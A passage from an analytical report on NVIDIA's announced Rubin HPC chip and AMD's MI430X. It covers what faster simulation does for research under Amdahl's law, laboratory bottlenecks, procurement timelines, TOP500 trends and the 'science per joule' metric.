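AMD also expects simulation to survive. In *Researchers ‘recognize that AI will never replace HPC,’ says AMD executive* (Roach, 2026), the executive, speaking around SC26, expected high-precision workloads to exist "for a very long time". AMD (2026) argues that AI models need accurate simulations to learn from because they inherit the flaws of numerically unstable training data. AMD is no more neutral than NVIDIA, since it sells a GPU with fast double-precision arithmetic for that purpose. "Never replace" is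 also a weak claim, because HPC could survive while surrogates take over much of its routine work. AMD accepts in *Discovery Through AI* that surrogates can replace computationally demanding parts of a simulation.

### How much does faster simulation speed up research?

The answer depends on how much of a project's time goes into simulation. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job leaves the other parts as slow as before. The resulting formula, Amdahl's law, is:

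overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

In this formula, p is the share of the original cycle time spent on simulation, and s is how many times faster simulation becomes. If simulation takes 60% of a research cycle and runs three times as fast, the new cycle takes 40% + 20% = 60% of the original time, making it 1.67 times as fast. The table also includes a simulation speedup of 1.8 times, the estimated gain over the current Rubin if NVIDIA's "3x" compares peak single-precision speed with Blackwell's.

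| Share of the cycle spent on simulation | Simulation 1.8 times as fast | Simulation 3 times as fast | Instant simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.10 | 1.15 | 1.25 |
| 60% | 1.36 | 1.67 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 1.67 | 2.5 | 10 |

When simulation takes 20% of the cycle, even a chip that finished every simulation instantly would make research only 1.25 times as fast.

*By how much can closed-loop frameworks accelerate computational materials discovery?* (Kavalsky, 2022) compared the time taken by automated and manual searches for catalysts. Automation, faster calculations and a better choice of candidates together made the automated search about ten times as fast. Adding surrogate models raised this to 15 to 20 times.

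Surrogates therefore sped up the automated search by only another factor of 1.5 to 2. If the surrogates' own running time was negligible, the simulations they replaced had taken between a third and a half of the automated search's time. By Amdahl's law, running those simulations three times as fast, instead of replacing them, would have made the search 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast. This is a rough estimate from one project, and the ledger covers only the computational part of discovery.

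AI agents can make faster simulation more valuable by shortening the human work around it, which raises simulation's share of the total time. In a hypothetical 100-hour cycle, simulation takes 20 hours, human work at a computer takes 40 and laboratory work takes 40. Making simulation three times as fast speeds up the whole cycle by a factor of 1.15. If an agent cuts the human work to four hours, the cycle falls to 64 hours and simulation takes 31% of it. The same threefold speedup in simulation then makes the cycle 1.26 times as fast.

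Without the laboratory step, the agent's cycle would take 24 hours, including 20 of simulation, and the faster chip would make the cycle 2.25 times as fast. NVIDIA's argument is strongest in this case. Engineers who compare hundreds of wing shapes before building one are close to this situation, and banks calculating their possible losses have no laboratory step.

### What if the laboratory is the bottleneck?

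Laboratories usually test candidates much more slowly than computers can propose them. In 2023, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory attempted to make 58 compounds in 17 days, or about 3.4 a day. Its team reported making 41, though other chemists disputed how many were new. If each simulation takes 20 GPU-hours, 100 GPUs can simulate 120 candidates a day. If 5% pass, the robotic laboratory would receive six a day, more than it could attempt. GPUs three times as fast would raise that to 18 a day, but the laboratory would still attempt only three or four.

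The robot had a recipe to try for each compound, but the AI models in the Discovered Materials benchmark almost never supplied one. Chemists might reasonably spend money on better synthesis planning or more robots before buying faster GPUs.

Drug development has an even longer physical stage, because a new medicine must go through years of clinical trials. If a drug takes ten years to develop and simulation accounts for three months of that, tripling the simulation speed saves two months, or less than 2% of the total. More accurate simulation could be worth more than those two months if it helped a company avoid a drug that would fail in trials, but speed contributes to that only if researchers use it to improve accuracy.

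### Do more simulations mean more discoveries?

More simulations often produce more false positives as well. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 works, and 90% of the good candidates and 1% of the bad ones pass a simulation. Out of 10,000 candidates, nine good ones and about 100 bad ones will pass. A laboratory that can test only 50 of these, chosen at random, will find about four that work.

Tripling the number of candidates to 30,000 gives 27 good ones among about 327 approvals. The laboratory can run only 50 tests, so it still finds about four good ones. Suppose instead that it keeps the original 10,000 candidates and uses the extra speed for a more detailed simulation that approves only 0.3% of the bad ones. The list shrinks to nine good candidates and about 30 bad ones, so the laboratory can test them all and find all nine.

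Extra detail doesn't always reduce errors this much. If the equations leave out an important effect, a finer grid or higher precision won't correct the resulting error. But a faster chip can help even when the laboratory is full, if researchers use it to improve the list rather than lengthen it.

Ranking the candidates also helps, but the gains shrink as the number of candidates grows. If thermal conductivity followed a bell curve with an average of 10 watts per metre-kelvin and a standard deviation of 5, the best of 100 random candidates would reach about 22.5, the best of 1,000 about 26.2, and the best of 10,000 about 29.3. A few real materials are extreme exceptions, such as diamond, which conducts heat about 200 times as well as that average. A very large search makes more sense when researchers hope to find such an exception, though surrogates are least reliable on unusual materials.

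### Would the extra demand go to Rubin HPC?

AI agents would make some kinds of faster simulation more valuable, but NVIDIA's reason for expecting demand only partly matches the chip's design. The argument that agents will use simulations to screen many candidates applies best to materials and molecules, but the current Rubin may already run many of those simulations well. Climate models would benefit more from Rubin HPC's promised improvements, but climate centres don't use them to screen thousands of candidates. Engineering design fits both the argument and the chip, since an agent can vary the shape of a turbine blade many times and simulate the airflow around each version.

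AI chips are also improving faster at AI than at simulation. NVIDIA rates its four-GPU Rubin node at up to four times the performance of Hopper, the H100's generation, for simulations and up to eight times for running AI models. At those maximum speedups, a workflow that spent half its time on each with Hopper would spend two-thirds of its time on simulation with Rubin. That larger share is a reason to build a faster chip for simulation, but the uneven speedup also makes surrogates faster relative to the simulations they replace.

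NVIDIA can profit from either outcome, since it can sell Rubins for surrogates and Rubin HPCs for simulations. Designing the chip is weak evidence that the company believes its own forecast, because the development cost is small for a company of its size. It has a good case that agents will lead to more simulation, but a weaker one that discoveries will speed up in proportion.

A long climate simulation benefits from a faster chip because each step has to wait for the previous one. Independent candidates can be simulated in parallel, so 30 current Rubins can get through a list of them about as quickly as ten GPUs that are each three times as fast. A laboratory screening candidates should therefore compare the cost of each completed simulation, including electricity. Demand for Rubin HPC will depend heavily on its price and power use, neither of which NVIDIA has disclosed.

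## What can a laboratory buy before 2028?

A laboratory that needs a new machine before 2028 can order systems with the current Rubin or plan for AMD's MI430X, which AMD expects to release in 2027. Rubin is faster at AI, but the MI430X has almost nine times as much native FP64 performance. NVIDIA has published too little about Rubin HPC to rank it against either chip.

### Current Rubin systems

NVIDIA's main Rubin product for simulation is the NVL4 node. In its June release about supercomputers, NVIDIA said it expected Bull, Dell, GIGABYTE, HPE and Supermicro to have NVL4 systems available in the fourth quarter of 2026. By early December, no one had publicly confirmed that any of these systems had reached a customer. The GPU itself already works in NVL72 racks, for which NVIDIA published measurements in August and results on MLPerf, an industry benchmark for AI, in November.

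A full NVL4 rack holds 36 nodes, or 144 GPUs. At 33 teraflops per GPU, the rack provides 4.75 petaflops of native FP64, which NVIDIA rounds up to 5. NVIDIA's claim that one rack can match machines on the TOP500 is plausible, since the 500th machine on the June 2025 list scored about 2.4 petaflops.

AMD already sells the MI355X, a GPU that heise online lists at 78.6 teraflops of native FP64, more than twice Rubin's speed. But the MI355X's memory delivers only 8 terabytes a second, so Rubin should be faster for memory-bound programs.

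### AMD's MI430X

AMD lists the MI430X with up to 432 gigabytes of HBM4, 23.3 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth and 288 teraflops of native FP64. The FP64 figure is an engineering projection from July 2026, and AMD warns that it could change before release.

AMD advertises 8.7 times Rubin's FP64 speed, 50% more memory and 6% more bandwidth. The bandwidth comparison uses Rubin's original target of 22 terabytes a second. AMD's bandwidth lead is 21% over Rubin's current figure of 19.2 terabytes a second.

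Few programs would run 8.7 times as fast. The table applies the earlier examples to both GPUs. The first two rows are theoretical maximums. The last compares NVIDIA's best result for emulated matrix multiplication with AMD's projection for High Performance Linpack (HPL), the TOP500 benchmark, which is mostly matrix multiplication.

| Program | Rubin (teraflops) | MI430X (teraflops) | MI430X's advantage |
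|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse matrix times vector, vector in cache | 3.2 | 3.9 | 1.2 times |
| Combustion model | 33 | 97 | 2.9 times |
| Large matrix multiplication | 175 (emulated) | about 190 (projected) | 1.1 times |

The combustion model gains the most from the MI430X because it can't use emulation. For matrix work, the MI430X's advantage depends on whether a laboratory trusts emulated results, and AMD and NVIDIA disagree about whether it should.

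The MI430X's extra memory may matter more to some buyers. A 1,728-gigabyte simulation fits on four MI430Xs but requires six Rubins. On a single GPU, however, 50% more memory allows only about 14% more grid points along each side, because the grid grows in three dimensions.

*AMD MI430X targets scientific computing and AI* (Peddie, 2026) describes a node with one AMD EPYC CPU and four MI430Xs, each connected directly to the other three. Each GPU can send 384 gigabytes a second to its neighbours, about a quarter of what Rubin can send over NVLink. For the cube of a billion cells, sending all six faces would take 125 microseconds, compared with 32 on Rubin. Reading and writing every cell takes at least 687 microseconds on the MI430X, so the exchange can still finish during the calculation. Programs that reshuffle all their data, such as those with large Fourier transforms, would lose more time.

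AMD also projects that the MI430X will be 3.96 to 5.57 times as fast as the MI300A, El Capitan's processor, on four scientific benchmarks. AMD measured the MI300A's results but estimated the MI430X's from engineering models and preliminary silicon targets.

### Can anyone rank Rubin HPC yet?

| | Rubin | MI430X | Rubin HPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | NVL4 systems planned for late 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
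| Processor blocks | 224 SMs | 256 work group processors | Undisclosed |
| CUDA cores | 28,672 | Not applicable | More than 50,000 |
| Memory | 288 gigabytes | 432 gigabytes | Undisclosed |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 19.2 | 23.3 | Undisclosed |
| Native vector FP64 (teraflops) | 33 | 288 | Undisclosed |
| Dense four-bit AI speed (petaflops) | 35 | 9.2 | Undisclosed |
| One-way bandwidth to nearby GPUs (terabytes a second) | 1.5 | 0.384 | Undisclosed |
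| Node for science | 4 GPUs, 2 CPUs | 4 GPUs, 1 CPU | 4 GPUs, 2 CPUs |

Guyot (2026) wrote in the headline of *Avec Rubin HPC, NVIDIA dévoile un monstre* that AMD had a head start. AMD's chip has the earlier release date, but core counts alone can't show which chip will be faster.

Preview figures also change. AMD's first preview of the MI430X gave a memory bandwidth of 19.6 terabytes a second, which AMD has since raised by 19%. In May 2026 AMD projected "more than 200" teraflops of FP64, and by July it was projecting 288. The bandwidth figure for Rubin fell. Changes of this size could reverse a close ranking, and Rubin HPC is further from release than the MI430X.

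The ranking will also depend on the program. If Rubin HPC has modest FP64 but handles scattered data well, it could beat the MI430X on irregular-mesh simulations and lose to it on combustion simulations. AMD might have a newer chip on sale by 2028, which would be the more relevant comparison for a laboratory buying then.

### Which laboratories have chosen which GPU?

| Machine | Laboratory | GPU | Builder |
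|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Lion | Leibniz Supercomputing Centre (LRZ), Germany | Rubin | HPE |
| Doudna | National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC), United States | Rubin | Dell |
| Mission, Vision and Veritas | Los Alamos, United States | Rubin | HPE |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge, United States | MI430X | HPE |
| Alice Recoque | French Alternative Energies and Atomic Energy Commission (CEA), France | MI430X | Eviden |
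| Herder | High-Performance Computing Center Stuttgart, Germany | MI430X | HPE |

LRZ plans to start Blue Lion in 2027 and expects it to have about 30 times the computing power of its current machine. NERSC will connect Doudna to scientific instruments elsewhere so that researchers can analyse measurements as they arrive. Los Alamos will use Mission for national security and Vision for open research. It plans to use Veritas for AI agents. Veritas will have a separate section with only Vera CPUs, which suits agents that run ordinary programs.

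The AMD orders include Alice Recoque, which AMD expects to exceed one exaflop (1,000 petaflops) on HPL. At AMD's projected 190 teraflops per GPU, that would take about 5,300 MI430Xs. Those GPUs would have more than 11 times the peak native FP64 throughput of the 4,034 Rubins planned for Los Alamos, but only about 1.6 times the total memory bandwidth. For memory-bound simulations, the performance gap between the two purchases would therefore be much smaller than the gap in peak FP64.

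AMD plans to deploy Discovery in 2028, the year NVIDIA plans to release Rubin HPC. Oak Ridge chose AMD for the system in 2025, before NVIDIA announced Rubin HPC.

### Who is winning new supercomputers?

Morgan (2026), in *AMD And Nvidia Are Neck And Neck In HPC Supercomputing*, puts AMD and NVIDIA about level in June 2026 among machines new to the TOP500. The comparison leaves out cloud and telecommunications companies, whose machines seldom do scientific work.

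The November list doesn't show clearly whether either company has moved ahead. Roach (2026) reports in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* that AMD's share is up 14% from a year earlier. The 40% covers the whole list, including machines installed years ago, so it isn't comparable with Morgan's result. AMD's and NVIDIA's shares can also overlap, so they shouldn't be treated as adding up to 100%. Perlmutter, NERSC's current supercomputer, can count for both because it has AMD CPUs and NVIDIA GPUs.

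Компьютерное Обозрение's *Ефект плато в ексафлопсну еру. Що показав 68-й рейтинг TOP500* (2026), a Ukrainian report, counts 27 new machines on the 68th TOP500 list, or 5.4% of the total, the lowest number in the list's 33 years. With so few additions, one very large machine can determine which company supplied more of the new capacity. Discovery or Alice Recoque could put AMD ahead in the year it joins.

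Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links the low number to AI data centres buying up new hardware. Morgan blames budgets more than technology for the slow growth of supercomputing. If both are right, laboratories are competing for chips with much richer customers, and a separate scientific GPU would help only if NVIDIA reserved enough factory capacity for it.

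*Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026), a Russian report from Открытые системы, names the only five machines on the Top500 list above one exaflop. AMD supplies the processors for two of them, El Capitan and Frontier, while Intel supplies those for Aurora and NVIDIA those for JUPITER. The fifth, China's LineShine, leads the list and has no GPUs. It also came first on HPCG, a benchmark of sparse calculations, with 22 petaflops to El Capitan's 17.4.

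### How do laboratories buy chips that don't exist yet?

A large supercomputer takes three or four years to buy. Oak Ridge asked for proposals for Discovery in 2024, chose HPE and AMD in 2025 and expects the machine in 2028. A typical purchase goes like this:

1. The centre writes its requirements and picks a set of its own programs as tests.
2. Manufacturers bid with chips that may be years from release. They often share confidential plans and predict how fast the test programs will run.
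3. The centre signs a contract that sets a price, a delivery date and minimum speeds.
4. While the manufacturer builds the machine, the centre prepares the power supply and cooling, and programmers adapt their software on earlier hardware.
5. The centre runs the test programs on the finished machine and accepts it if they are fast enough.

LRZ and NERSC had both chosen Rubin by June 2025, more than a year before NVIDIA showed results from working racks.

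A centre that wants a machine in 2029 may be writing its requirements now, so the November 2026 announcement is well timed for NVIDIA. The centre can invite bids that include Rubin HPC even though NVIDIA has published almost no specifications, because a bidder would have to promise speeds on the centre's own programs. Large buyers may already have confidential figures, but smaller ones usually have to rely on what NVIDIA publishes.

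A laboratory that waits loses computing time, however. Suppose it can have an MI430X machine in mid-2027 or a Rubin HPC machine at the end of 2028. By mid-2032, the first would have run for five years and the second for three and a half, so the Rubin HPC machine would have to be 1.43 times as fast to finish the same amount of work. A laboratory whose existing machine can keep running until 2029 loses less by waiting.

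### What is "science per joule"?

Two days after announcing Rubin HPC, NVIDIA published *Connecting Energy Use to Scientific Output with Science per Joule* (2026), which proposes comparing hardware by science per joule, the amount of useful scientific work a machine does for each joule of energy. According to ServerNews' *Наукоёмкость в джоулях* (2026), NVIDIA's examples of such work include running a simulation, predicting a protein's structure and designing a new protein.

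NVIDIA aims the measure at centres with a fixed power budget. For them, it determines total output:

results per second = power supply in watts × science per joule

A centre with 10 megawatts for its computers can use 10 million joules every second. If a simulation uses a billion joules, the centre can finish 864 a day. Halving the energy per simulation doubles that to 1,728, even if each one takes as long as before.

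The fastest way to run a program may not use the least energy. In an earlier investigation on its Selene supercomputer, NVIDIA hypothesized that adding GPUs raises power by a larger factor than it speeds up the job, so the job uses more energy. In the extreme example of the billion-cell cube, 1,000 GPUs are at most 360 times as fast as one, so they would use about 2.8 times as much energy if every GPU drew constant power.

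Godoy et al. (2025) explored "science/Joule" measurements on two NVIDIA GPU systems and one AMD system before NVIDIA's announcement. Oak Ridge National Laboratory says mixing single and double precision saved 6% to 25% of the energy in a materials program and up to 45% in an astrophysics program on NVIDIA GPUs. The AMD hardware showed no such benefit. A chip's science per joule therefore depends partly on the software, and results from one program may not hold for another.

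The Green500, a companion to the TOP500, ranks supercomputers by operations per joule on HPL, which can be a poor guide to their efficiency on other work. Particle News (2026) reported a Supermicro design that uses 3.2 megawatts for up to 1,152 Rubins. At peak speed they would do about 12 billion native FP64 operations per joule, or 63 billion with emulated matrix multiplication. Emulation would save no energy in a sparse-matrix program, because memory limits the program's speed either way.

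The same design shows why a centre would want to know how much power Rubin HPC needs. The design needs about 2.8 kilowatts per Rubin, including the GPU's share of the CPUs and other equipment. If Rubin HPC ran a given program 1.8 times as fast, a power-limited centre would get more science from it than from Rubins with the same power only if each new GPU needed less than 5 kilowatts, counted the same way. For a memory-bound program that ran 1.23 times as fast, the limit would be 3.4 kilowatts, which a four-die chip could plausibly exceed.

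One weakness of science per joule as a sales measure is that the manufacturer can choose the task. Results from different fields also can't be compared, because protein structures and years of simulated climate have no common unit. A centre would learn more by measuring the energy its own programs use, including the energy for cooling and networking.

### How reliable are NVIDIA's dates?

NVIDIA has usually produced its main chips within a few months of the planned date, but it has changed some specifications and shelved one product.

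| Product | Announced | Planned for | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace CPU | April 2021 | Early 2023 | Full production of the version joined to a GPU by May 2023; first supercomputers in 2024 |
| Blackwell | March 2024 | Later in 2024 | NVIDIA had to fix a manufacturing problem; volume shipments began around the end of 2024 |
| Rubin | June 2024 | 2026 | Working racks by August 2026; memory bandwidth 13% and NVLink 17% below target |
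| Rubin Ultra | March 2025 | Second half of 2027 | Reportedly cut from four dies to two |
| Rubin CPX | September 2025 | End of 2026 | Shelved |

Grace is the closest precedent for Rubin HPC. NVIDIA announced it almost two years ahead, and its first two customers, the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and Los Alamos, planned to have their machines running in 2023. Los Alamos unveiled Venado in April 2024, and the Swiss centre opened Alps that September. The chip was only a few months late, but the laboratories waited longer because a supercomputer also needs racks, networks, cooling and months of testing.

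AMD's customers have had delays too. In 2020 the US government expected delivery of El Capitan in early 2023, but the complete machine did not enter the TOP500 until November 2024.

If Rubin HPC follows Grace's schedule, laboratories might not have large machines running before 2029, even if NVIDIA ships the first chips in 2028. The risk of cancellation is harder to estimate. NVIDIA has not cancelled its flagship AI chips, but it did cancel CPX, which was a specialised addition to the range like Rubin HPC. A centre that wants Rubin HPC could reduce the risk with a contract that lets it take another GPU at an agreed price if the chip is late or slower than promised.
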